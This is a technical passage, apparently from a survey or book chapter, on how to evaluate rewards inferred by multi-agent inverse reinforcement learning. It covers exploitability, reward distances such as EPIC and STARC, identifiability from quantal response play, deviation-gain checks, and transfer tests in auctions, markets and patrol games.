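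Viano and colleagues tried three sets of features in the 3 × 3 race. Simple copying fitted the recorded moves perfectly with all three, so the fit could not be used to tell which copies were exploitable. Exploitability fell to zero only with features from a linear neural network. It stayed high when every state and action had its own feature, and with hand-made features based on the players' relative positions.

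Viano and colleagues also give an algorithm that queries the demonstrators, with a guarantee that depends on the number of features, not states. It rewards an exploring player for reaching states and actions whose features are still rare in the data, and it records how the demonstrator responds there. In the race, it worked with either the separate features or the relative positions, but it converged faster with the relative positions, which need 80 features instead of 288.

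For larger games, Viano and colleagues replaced the fixed features with features that a neural network learns during exploration. The demonstrators were programs that play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, ordinary copying with a neural network still produced an exploitable policy, while the exploring version lowered the Nash gap. Connect Four is too large to calculate the gap exactly, so they measured how often the learned policy won as the first player against an approximate best response and against perfect solvers with increasing amounts of noise.

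| Opponent | Exploration, then copying | Copying alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Solver, least noise | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Solver, most noise | 97% | 54% |

The first player can always force a win in Connect Four, so a flawless copy would score 100% in every row. If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the policy learned from copying alone has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. Exploration improved the results against every opponent, but the resulting policy's exploitability is still at least about 0.79.

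## Comparing the inferred reward with the true reward

A policy can play well even when the inferred reward is wrong, so an evaluator who knows the true reward should also compare the two directly. This comparison requires no training or game play, but the obvious ways of measuring the difference can be badly wrong.

### Error and correlation

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between two rewards. Lin and colleagues used it for the shot probabilities in their soccer study. Some evaluators first rescale each reward to run from 0 to 1. Others use the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if one reward is an increasing linear function of the other and −1 if it is a decreasing one. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the rewards' ranks, so it depends only on how the values are ordered.

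Suppose a courier is either in town or at the port, and at each step stays or travels to the other place. The true reward is 1 for each trip from town to port and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.5. The best policy is to travel at every step. The table compares five inferred rewards with the true one. The four numbers are the rewards for staying in town, travelling to the port, travelling back, and staying at the port.

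| Inferred reward | Values | RMSE | RMSE after rescaling | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the true reward | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 4.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward plus 5 | 5, 6, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward with shaping | 0, −1, 4, 2 | 2.45 | 0.77 | −0.68 | −0.77 |
| Reward for staying at the port | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1 | −1 |

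The multiple, the shifted reward and the shaped reward all rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, but all three have a higher RMSE than the reversed reward. Rescaling and correlation correct for the multiple and the shift, but not for the shaping.

Potential shaping is the harmless change described earlier, which adds F(s) and subtracts γ times F at the next state. Here F is 4 at the port and 0 in town. The courier now receives a reward of −1 for reaching the port and 4 for leaving it, which gives the same discounted total as before. Yet the shaped reward scores worse on all four measures than the reward for staying at the port, under which the courier makes one trip and then does no more work.

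A constant shift is harmless here only because the game never ends. If a player can end the game, adding 5 to the reward at every step gives them a reason to prolong it. Rescaling to the range 0–1 depends only on the smallest and largest values. If an algorithm wrongly infers a reward of 100 for one state, rescaling pushes all the others towards 0.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that ignores all three harmless changes.

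The calculation starts by removing any shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step from state s when the evaluator draws the action and the next state at random, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over random states. The corrected reward is

$$C(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-m(s)+\gamma\,m(s')-\gamma\,\bar m.$$

If R contains the shaping term F(s) − γF(s′), then m(s) contains F(s) minus a constant. Subtracting m(s) therefore cancels F(s), adding γm(s′) cancels −γF(s′), and the last term cancels the remaining constants.

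For the courier's true reward, m is 0.5 in town and 0 at the port, and m̄ is 0.25. The corrected rewards are −0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and −0.125. For the shaped reward, m is −0.5 in town and 3 at the port, and m̄ is 1.25. The corrected rewards are the same four numbers.

The evaluator then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

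$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. When all four transitions are equally common in the sample, the multiple of the true reward, the shifted reward and the shaped reward are all at distance 0 from the true reward. The reward for staying at the port is at distance 0.75, and the reversed reward is at distance 1.

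Unlike the correlation, this distance satisfies the triangle inequality. If the true reward is difficult to query, an evaluator can build a substitute within 0.05 of it and compare many inferred rewards with the substitute. Each inferred reward's distance to the substitute is then within 0.05 of its distance to the true reward.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, which is the true score that a player gives up by following the best policy for the inferred reward:

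$$\text{regret}\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}.$$

Here ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward. K measures how well the sample covers the transitions made by each reward's optimal policy. At any step, neither policy makes a transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the sample. In the courier example K is 4, so the limit multiplies the distance by 128 and by ‖R‖₂. The courier can't lose more than 1.33, so the limit is informative only for distances of about 0.02 or less.

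The limit is loose, but it holds for any transition rules, as long as the sample covers the transitions that occur under them. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid, one of which includes a cliff that carries a penalty beside the shortest route. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best policy, so a test based on play could not tell them apart. If the player sometimes slips, the best policy for the cliff reward takes a detour. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

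### A test in a maze with a moved wall

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts performance, using a simulated maze in which a point moves around a wall to a goal. They inferred rewards by four methods and measured each one's distance from the true reward. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

Regression learns from examples labelled with their true reward, the preference method from comparisons between stretches of behaviour, and the two versions of AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) from demonstrations. Mirage, a reward the researchers designed to make the distance misleading, matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives two distances, one measured on transitions from random play and one on a mixture of random and demonstrator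 play. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC, random play | EPIC, mixture | True score, original maze | True score, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
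| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four inferred rewards, those with small EPIC distances also had good scores in both mazes. But two of the rewards were good and two were bad, so the test shows that EPIC can tell good rewards from bad ones but doesn't show whether it can rank similar rewards.

For Mirage, the distance depends heavily on the sample. Random play seldom reaches the remote spot, and the demonstrator goes there even less often. On the demonstrator's transitions alone, the distance is 0.00005, although a policy trained on Mirage does about as badly as the worst in the table. The mixture reveals the problem because the demonstrator gets past the wall and the random moves then lead away from the goal. For the four inferred rewards, changing the sample changed the distance by less than a factor of two and didn't affect the ranking.

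The policies that AIRL trained alongside the rewards did well in the original maze, scoring −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. The rewards were apparently reasonable only for the transitions that the original policies made.

### DARD and STARC

EPIC draws the next state at random, so it evaluates the inferred reward on impossible moves, such as jumping through the wall, where the reward can take arbitrary values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, which uses the game's transition rules to draw possible next states. However, DARD suits only cases in which the rules will stay much the same, and a common reason for inferring a reward is to use it under new rules.

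*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that DARD places no limit on regret and can still depend on impossible transitions. In its example, three states follow one another in a fixed loop whatever the player does. Two rewards that differ only on transitions outside the loop have a positive DARD distance, even though any given policy scores the same under both.

Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also ignores a change that EPIC counts. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 in one of them and 0 in the other has the same expected value as 1 in both. One version of STARC removes this difference and the shaping together. It fixes any policy π, such as random play, and replaces the reward with

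$$C(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]-V^{\pi}(s),$$

which is how much better action a is than π's average choice in state s. The evaluator then divides each corrected reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. For the courier, with π choosing at random, the corrected rewards are the same four numbers as under EPIC.

STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on regret. Suppose one policy scores at least as high as another under the inferred reward. Switching to the first policy then lowers the true score by at most a constant times the STARC distance, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible true scores. Some such switch also lowers it by at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient to guarantee low regret. EPIC lacks this guarantee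 because its upper bound is proportional to the size of the reward, which heavy shaping can make enormous without changing the gap between the best and worst scores.

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring the difference between two rewards, using 49,152 pairs of rewards on random single-player problems with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Using absolute instead of squared differences raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Poorly chosen measures of size and distance reduced EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.052, so evaluators should be careful about changing those steps.

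In large problems, the evaluator has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate can be too high. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, although the correct distance was 0. They estimated 1.71 for a reversed reward. The estimates still ranked five rewards in a sensible order, but each was hard to interpret on its own.

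The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents EPIC, DARD and STARC as the distances for this purpose. An exact EPIC calculation needs every possible transition, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses cases in which the sample contains few of them. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a robot's reward to have a small EPIC distance, so EPIC is no longer an independent test of that reward.

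### What changes when there are other players

The limits on regret above apply to a single decision-maker, and Skalse and colleagues leave the case of several players to future work. The earlier example of the ranger and the poacher shows why the limits don't hold for several players. Suppose three sites are worth 1.01, 1.00 and 0 to the poacher, and the algorithm infers 1.00, 1.01 and 0. The EPIC distance is only 0.009. The poacher would lose only 0.01 by acting on the inferred reward, but a ranger who relies on it waits at the wrong site every day.

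Correlation can also be high despite a large error when equilibrium players mix their actions. In the first round of Raghavan's example, player 1 gets 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the algorithm infers 30 instead of 3. The Spearman correlation is 1, the Pearson correlation is 0.95 and the EPIC distance is 0.15. But the equilibrium probability of A falls from 25% to 3%, and player 1's policy becomes exploitable by 0.65 in a game with a value of 0.75. *ARMS* (2026) proves that in deterministic settings, changing the rewards without changing their total order preserves the Nash equilibria. When players mix, outcomes depend on chance, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order.

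Games also allow a harmless change to the reward that none of these distances removes. In a one-shot game, adding any function of the other players' actions to a player's payoff leaves that player's best responses unchanged, because the player can't influence the added amount. For example, player 1 in rock-paper-scissors might get an extra 10 whenever the opponent throws rock. The correlation between the old and new payoff tables is then only 0.17, and the EPIC distance is 0.64, nearly as large as for unrelated rewards.

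*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) considers changes that act separately on each player's payoff in each outcome. It proves that the only such changes that preserve best responses in every game are positive rescaling and adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's action. In a one-shot game, an evaluator can remove the added amount by subtracting, for each action of the opponent, the player's average payoff over the player's own actions. In the example, this restores the original table.

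The change preserves the equilibria only if each player has a separate reward. If the algorithm infers one zero-sum table, player 2 loses the 10 that player 1 gains and has good reason to stop throwing rock. Even with separate rewards, the change can affect which equilibrium the players prefer. If each hunter in the Stag Hunt gets a large bonus whenever the partner hunts hare, both do better when they both hunt hare than when they both hunt stag, although the equilibria are the same.

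In a game with many steps, a player's actions can affect the windfall by changing which states the game reaches. Suppose player 1 can choose between two rooms, and the opponent throws rock more often in the east room. Giving player 1 a bonus of 10 each time the opponent throws rock then makes the east room more attractive, which can change player 1's best response.

An algorithm could compensate by subtracting γ times the windfall that player 1 can expect at the next step. The terms would then cancel over the game, as they do in shaping. But the expected windfall depends on how often the opponent throws rock in each room, so the compensation works only against one particular opponent policy. Against any other, the altered reward may have different best responses.

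Potential shaping avoids this problem because F depends only on the state. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of every Markov game. Any other added reward that depends on the current and next states may change the equilibria of some game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that F must not depend on the other players' actions, and contrasts shaping with bonuses that reward one player when another does well. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

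### MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL

Yu and colleagues evaluated MA-AIRL, their multi-agent version of AIRL, by the correlation between inferred and true rewards, as Wang and Klabjan had done for the chasing game. They compared it with MA-GAIL, a multi-agent version of the imitation method GAIL. Both methods train two networks for each player. The policy network chooses actions, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from a demonstrator. The policy network receives a higher reward when its actions look like a demonstrator's.

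In MA-GAIL, the inferred reward is the logarithm of D, the discriminator's output. This works early in training, when the discriminator can still find differences between the policy and the demonstrators. Once the policy copies the demonstrators perfectly, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every action, so all actions get the same reward and the reward contains no information about what the demonstrators wanted.

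MA-AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed form:

$$D=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here π is the learned policy, whose probabilities the algorithm can compute, and f is the function it trains. When D is 0.5 everywhere, f equals ln π, so f still differs between actions. For example, if demonstrators choose one of two actions 88% of the time, f is higher for that action by ln(0.88/0.12), or 2.0. MA-AIRL then splits f into a reward g and a shaping term, and returns g as the inferred reward.

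The researchers trained demonstrators on the true reward and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps for each of three tasks. The two cooperative tasks were covering three landmarks together and the communication task described earlier. On these tasks, MA-GAIL's rewards had Spearman correlations of 0.79 and 0.88 with the true reward, and Pearson correlations of 0.56 and 0.61. MA-AIRL's correlations were higher on both measures. The third task was keep-away, a competitive task in which the adversary didn't know which landmark the agent was trying to reach.

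| Inferred reward in the competitive task | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, Spearman | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Agent, Pearson | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Adversary, Spearman | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Adversary, Pearson | 0.39 | 0.67 |

In the landmark-covering task, the researchers also tracked the Pearson correlation between the inferred and true rewards during training. MA-GAIL's correlation started high and then fell dramatically, while MA-AIRL's stayed high, as the two formulas predict. The correlation reported for MA-GAIL therefore depends on when training stopped, and its reward can get worse as its imitation improves.

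Part of MA-AIRL's advantage may come from the shaping term. The researchers correlated total rewards over whole episodes, and shaping changes those totals by an amount that depends on the starting state. When starting states vary, this can make equivalent rewards look different. In a simple test by Gleave and colleagues, two equivalent rewards were 0.56 apart under a distance based on episode totals, but less than 0.001 apart under EPIC. MA-AIRL can leave shaping out of its reported reward and MA-GAIL can't, so the correlations may exaggerate the difference between their rewards.

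Yu and colleagues also played the learned policies against the demonstrators in the competitive task. With demonstrators on both sides, the agent averaged −6.80. Agents trained by MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL averaged −6.79 and −6.98, and these scores varied by about 0.3 between training runs. The demonstrator agent averaged −7.37 against the adversary trained by MA-AIRL and −6.92 against the one trained by MA-GAIL. A lower score means a stronger adversary, so the MA-AIRL adversary was apparently stronger than the demonstrator it had learned from.

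MA-GAIL's adversary was about as strong as the demonstrator, although its reward had a Pearson correlation of only 0.39 with the true reward. These contests used the policies that each method had trained along with its reward. As in the maze experiment, such policies can play well even if a new policy trained on the final reward would not.

### When play can identify the reward

A large reward error may come from the algorithm or from a record that doesn't contain enough information. Freihaut and Ramponi study the second possibility by describing the whole set of rewards that fit an equilibrium. Suppose each player always takes the same action in a given state. A player's reward for the equilibrium actions must then equal V(s) minus γ times the expected V at the next state, where V can be any function of the state. If the player alone deviates, the reward can be at most the value of the same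 expression. The equilibrium condition does not restrict the reward when other players deviate. With 25 actions on each side, it therefore restricts only 25 of a player's 625 rewards in each state.

Quantal response play reveals more. Freihaut and Ramponi return to the Stag Hunt and give both hunters the same rewards: 3 for joint stag hunting, 1 for joint hare hunting and 0 for a mismatch. One hunter has a rationality λ of 0.5 and hunts stag 78% of the time, while the other has a λ of 1 and hunts stag 89% of the time. Let x be the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare. The logit formula gives

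$$0.89x-0.11y=\frac{\ln(0.78/0.22)}{0.5},\qquad 0.78x-0.22y=\ln(0.89/0.11).$$

The solution is about x = 3 and y = 1, which matches the true rewards. It rules out the earlier reward table in which stag was always better, because y is negative there. But x and y give only the advantage of one action over the other for each action of the partner. Adding any function of the partner's action to a hunter's reward would leave x and y unchanged, so play can't determine the four rewards. The calculation also requires the rewards to be symmetric and both values of λ to be known and different. If the hunters were equally rational and played the same policy, the two equations would be identical.

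Without such symmetry, quantal response play reveals only how each action's reward compares with the others' on average over the opponent's actual mix of actions. Freihaut and Ramponi find one exception, for zero-sum games whose reward is the sum of two parts, each depending on the state and only one player's action. Play then determines each part up to a constant. This condition excludes even rock-paper-scissors, because in a one-shot game that meets it, a player's best action doesn't depend on the opponent's.

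For zero-sum games whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, Liao and colleagues count how often each player takes each action, put these frequencies into the linear equations from the logit formula, and find the weights that fit best. If the equations determine the weights, the total squared error in the payoff table is at most proportional to

$$\frac{m^2+n^2}{N}$$

for N observed rounds and m and n actions, apart from a term for the confidence level. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. If the equations don't determine the weights, Liao and colleagues return a set of possible rewards, which approaches the true set at the same rate.

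Rare actions slow this down because the formula uses the logarithm of each frequency. An action taken 1% of the time will occur about 10 times in 1,000 rounds, give or take 3, so its logarithm will be off by about 0.3, compared with 0.03 for an action taken half the time. Dividing this error by λ gives the error in the inferred payoff. Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee is even more sensitive to rare actions. Halving the probability of the least likely action multiplies the required number of observations by 16.

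For games with many steps, Liao and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities are linear in the features, and that play reaches every state at every step with at least some minimum probability. The error again falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded games. Few large games meet the second condition, so they also propose estimating the policies with a formula shared by all states. The estimates then only need to be accurate on average over the states that play reaches.

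All these results require the evaluator to know λ. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (November 2025) infers λ along with the reward and proves that both errors fall at the same square-root rate. In its simulations, each player had ten actions, the reward had five features, the true weights had an overall size of 1, and λ was 0.5.

| λ used by the algorithm | Average error in the weights after 10,000 rounds |
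|---|---|
| Estimated from play | 0.12 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.04 |

Doubling λ halves the inferred weights and halving λ doubles them, which explains almost all of the two large errors. The weights keep the right proportions, so the EPIC distance would hardly change and the inferred game would have almost the same Nash equilibria. The blind method's low error depends on being given the correct overall size of the weights. If that size is wrong, the weights are wrong by the same factor, but their proportions don't change.

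## Testing the inferred reward by solving the game it defines

Outside experiments, evaluators don't have a true reward to compare with, but they can still check whether the recorded play makes sense under the inferred reward. If the demonstrators played an equilibrium, none of them could have scored more under a correct reward by changing policy if the others kept theirs. To test whether the reward carries over to new conditions, evaluators can change the game, solve it again under the inferred reward and see how well the new policy does.

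### The demonstrators' gain from deviating

The first check adds up what each demonstrator could have gained:

$$G(\hat r)=\sum_i\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}\hat V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi^E_{-i}}-\hat V_i^{\pi^E}\Big].$$

Here πᴱ denotes the demonstrators' policies and V̂ the expected score under the inferred reward r̂. This quantity is the NashConv of those policies under r̂ instead of the true reward. Calculating it requires one best response per player.

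Suppose two demonstrators play each throw of rock-paper-scissors a third of the time, and an algorithm infers that a win with rock is worth 2 points instead of 1. Under that reward, rock earns an average of 1/3 of a point per round, paper 0 and scissors −1/3. Each demonstrator could have gained 1/3 of a point per round by always throwing rock, so G is 2/3. The evaluator can reject this reward without knowing the true one.

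In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) infer rewards by minimising G. They treat the problem as a contest between a "stabilizer", which chooses the reward's parameters to make G small, and a "destabilizer", which chooses a deviation for each demonstrator to make G large. The algorithm adjusts both choices in small steps. In the example, the destabilizer shifts both players towards rock, and the stabilizer lowers the prize for a win with rock until the shift brings no gain.

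Finding an equilibrium is hard in general, but finding a reward that explains a given equilibrium can be much easier, because the demonstrators' policies stay fixed during the search. Goktas and colleagues prove that their algorithm runs in polynomial time if each player's score is concave in that player's own policy and each possible gain is convex in the parameters. A reward that is a weighted sum of known features meets the second condition. They prove a similar guarantee for Markov games, but there, halving the permitted G multiplies the number of steps by about a thousand.

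They tested the method on economic games with known parameters, generating 500 of each kind. In a Fisher market, sellers set prices and buyers with fixed budgets decide what to buy. Two firms compete by choosing quantities in the Cournot game and prices in the Bertrand game.

| Game | Unknown parameters | Average G | Games with true parameters recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher market, linear buyers | Budgets | 0.0018 | 100% |
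| Fisher market, linear buyers | Budgets and preferences | 0.0119 | 12% |
| Fisher market, Cobb–Douglas buyers | Budgets and preferences | 0.0004 | 99.6% |
| Fisher market, Leontief buyers | Budgets and preferences | 0.1949 | 1% |
| Cournot | Firms' parameters | 0.0000 | 95.2% |
| Bertrand | Firms' parameters | 0.0011 | 78% |

With linear buyers and unknown preferences, the inferred parameters explained the play well but were usually wrong. A linear buyer spends everything on the goods that offer the best value for money, so its purchases show only that the other goods were worse value. A Cobb–Douglas buyer spends a fixed share of the budget on each good, and those shares reveal its preferences. Leontief buyers want goods in fixed proportions, which gives their payoffs sharp corners that gradient methods handle badly. The true parameters would have made G zero, so G was 0.1949 because the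 search failed.

Goktas and colleagues also modelled Spain's electricity market as a game between resellers and consumers. They fitted the model to hourly prices and demand, then used it to predict prices up to 2020. Its mean squared error was half that of ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. The stated training and test periods both include 2018, which may make both methods look more accurate than they are. Prediction is a useful check when nobody knows the true reward, but this test can't show how the inferred reward would perform under different market rules.

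### Rewards that pass too easily

A reward of zero everywhere makes G zero for any record of play. With imperfect demonstrators, this reward even scores better than the true reward. For example, if both players use the 40–30–30 policy, each could gain 0.1 by deviating, so the true reward has a G of 0.2.

Scaling down a reward also shrinks G, so an evaluator should report G relative to the range of possible scores. This still doesn't detect every empty reward. For example, if each player gets 1 whenever the opponent throws rock, scores vary, but nobody can influence their own score, so G is again zero.

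Computing G for some other play as a control detects both of these rewards. If both players always throw rock, G is 2 under the true reward but still 0 under the zero reward and the windfall. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter condition called utility matching. Any policy that is optimal under the inferred reward must score about as well as the demonstrator's under every reward the method allows. The zero reward fails this condition because it makes every policy optimal.

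A reward can pass all these checks and still be useless when the game changes. If a demonstrator always takes the same action in each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other explains the record perfectly. But this reward only describes what the demonstrator did, so the same actions remain optimal even in a changed game.

When demonstrators make mistakes, the smallest G may also belong to the wrong reward. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), which infers how much advertisers value a click, therefore pairs each possible value with the regret it implies instead of choosing a single value. The regret is how much more the advertiser could have earned from the best fixed bid.

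Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested this approach on 120 people to whom they had assigned values. Groups of five bid for advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second, and each person earned between 21 and 45 coins per click. The bids never settled into an equilibrium, but the values estimated by minimizing regret were at least as accurate as those estimated by methods that assume equilibrium.

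The errors were large for players with low values. Players with the lowest value gave up more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest gave up less than 6%. Players with low values overbid, apparently because they disliked losing. Half of the sessions used an auction in which bidding one's true value is always best. There, someone with a value of 21 who always bids 30 looks like a rational bidder with a value of 30.

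### New opponents

To test whether an inferred reward transfers, the evaluator changes the rules or the opponents, solves the new game under that reward, and scores the resulting policy under the true reward. Lin and colleagues did this by changing the exchange rate in soccer, while Fu and colleagues changed the opponents.

Their method infers each player's reward separately, holding the other players' policies fixed as recorded. They first applied it to Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. In the recorded play, driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight.

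The method gave driver 1 a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight. Driver 2 got 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving. These rewards explain the record perfectly, but they don't depend on what the other driver does. If driver 2 meets someone else who always goes straight, going straight still has the higher inferred reward, so driver 2 crashes and gets −10 instead of the −1 for swerving.

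Fu and colleagues call a reward player-agnostic if, whatever the opponents' policies, a player's best achievable score is nearly the same under the inferred reward as under the true one. This definition can miss a serious error. Suppose a player gets 1 for matching an opponent's coin, but the algorithm infers a reward of 1 for not matching it. Against any opponent, the best achievable score is the same under both rewards. If the opponent shows heads 80% of the time, for example, that score is 0.8. But a player who maximizes the inferred reward against this opponent shows tails and matches only 20% of the time. Scoring this player's policy under the true reward reveals the error.

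In auctions, an evaluator can infer the reward from play. The evaluator knows the payment rule, so the only unknown is how much each bidder values the item, and under mild assumptions different valuations lead to different equilibrium bids. For example, if two bidders have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the winner pays their own bid, each bids half their valuation in equilibrium, so a bid of 0.3 implies a valuation of 0.6.

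Fu and colleagues simulated four bidders in a smoothed version of this auction, where a higher bid makes winning more likely but not certain. They inferred player 1's reward once as a neural network and once as a single unknown valuation. They then lowered the average valuations of the other three bidders by 1 and solved the auction again. The table shows player 1's average payoff.

| Basis of player 1's bids | Original rivals | Rivals with lower valuations |
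|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copy of the original bidding policy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Inferred reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Inferred reward, valuation only | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against the new rivals, player 1 lost about 21% of the payoff available with the true reward when it used the neural network's reward, but only 1% when it used the inferred valuation. The neural network's reward did no better than copying the old policy, so inferring it brought no benefit. The valuation did well because the researchers had already supplied the rest of the reward, including the payment rule. Fixing those parts in advance would do harm if the payment rule were wrong.

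### New rules

Even in an auction, the record of play may not fully determine the reward. In *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019) consider a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The seller accepts no bid below 0.5, so bidders who value the item at less than 0.5 lose with any bid below that, and their bids show only that their valuations are below 0.5. The recorded bids therefore allow fairly precise predictions of revenue if the seller raises the minimum, but only vague ones if the seller lowers it.

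Peysakhovich and colleagues predict a range of revenues. They compute the highest and lowest revenue consistent with the recorded play, assuming that no bidder could gain more than ε by deviating in either the old game or the new one.

The range can be wide even when ε is small. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one bids Δ below their valuation. The underbid loses them profit only if the other bid falls in the gap, which happens with probability Δ, and the average loss is then Δ/2. Their expected loss is therefore only Δ²/2, but if both bidders underbid by Δ, expected revenue falls by about Δ. With ε = 0.01, Δ can be 0.14, which reduces expected revenue from 0.33 to about 0.2. The inferred valuations may also be too low, which would reduce the lowest prediction further. A reward under which the demonstrators could gain almost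 nothing by changing their strategies can therefore still predict the effect of new rules badly.

### Learning from more than one opponent

Bergerault and colleagues let the learner choose its own policies, and they judge the inferred reward by how well the resulting policy does against an opponent who responds to it. To prove that one fixed policy can be insufficient, they use two games that look identical in the record. In both, the leader scores 1 when the follower chooses "yes" and 0 otherwise. As the leader plays A more often, the follower's preference for "yes" grows in the first game and shrinks in the second. If the leader has always played A half the time, the follower says yes half the time in both games. With a rationality of 2, always playing A would raise that to 73% in the first game and lower it to 27% in the second. The record doesn't show which would happen, but trying a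 different mix would.

The main experiment simulates Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a game built from records of elephant movements. A ranger chooses among 23 patrol routes and a poacher among 23 sites. The poacher's reward depends on each site's value and how well the patrol covers it. Bergerault and colleagues' method picks patrols whose outcomes should reveal the most about that reward. They compared it with several other methods, including one that fits the reward in the same way but uses only responses to a single, already optimal patrol policy.

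After 1,600 observed choices, these two methods produced similarly good patrols for the ranger's original objective. The researchers then used the same inferred rewards to plan patrols for ten new objectives, each with different priorities among the sites. The method that chose its own patrols did clearly better on these, an advantage that a test on the original objective alone would mostly have missed. The simulated poacher makes mistakes in exactly the way all the methods assume, which works in their favour.

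Varying the rules can help in the same way. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a single decision-maker whose demonstrations they can collect under several sets of transition rules. Their method first cycles through all the sets, then picks those that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. It needs far fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers, and its guarantee holds for any new transition rules.

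### Reward error or solver error?

A policy that plays badly in the new game doesn't prove that the inferred reward is wrong. As Gleave and colleagues point out, the solver may have failed to find a good policy for that reward.

To separate the two sources of error, the evaluator can run the same solver on the true reward, with the same amount of training:

$$V^{*}-V(\pi_{\hat r})=\big[V^{*}-V(\pi_{r})\big]+\big[V(\pi_{r})-V(\pi_{\hat r})\big].$$

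Here π_r and π_r̂ are the policies that the solver finds under the true and inferred rewards, V is a policy's true score against a fixed opponent, and V* is the best possible score. The first bracket is the solver's error, and the second is the further loss from using the inferred reward. The true-reward row in Fu and colleagues' auction table helps separate the two.

The second bracket can be negative. In Gleave and colleagues' maze with the moved wall, a policy trained on the true reward scored −6.6, while one trained on a reward inferred from preferences scored −5.0. Sampling error aside, the policy trained on the true reward therefore fell at least 1.6 short of the best possible score. Policies trained on the true reward and the regression reward differed by only 0.3 in that maze, which means little given a shortfall that large.

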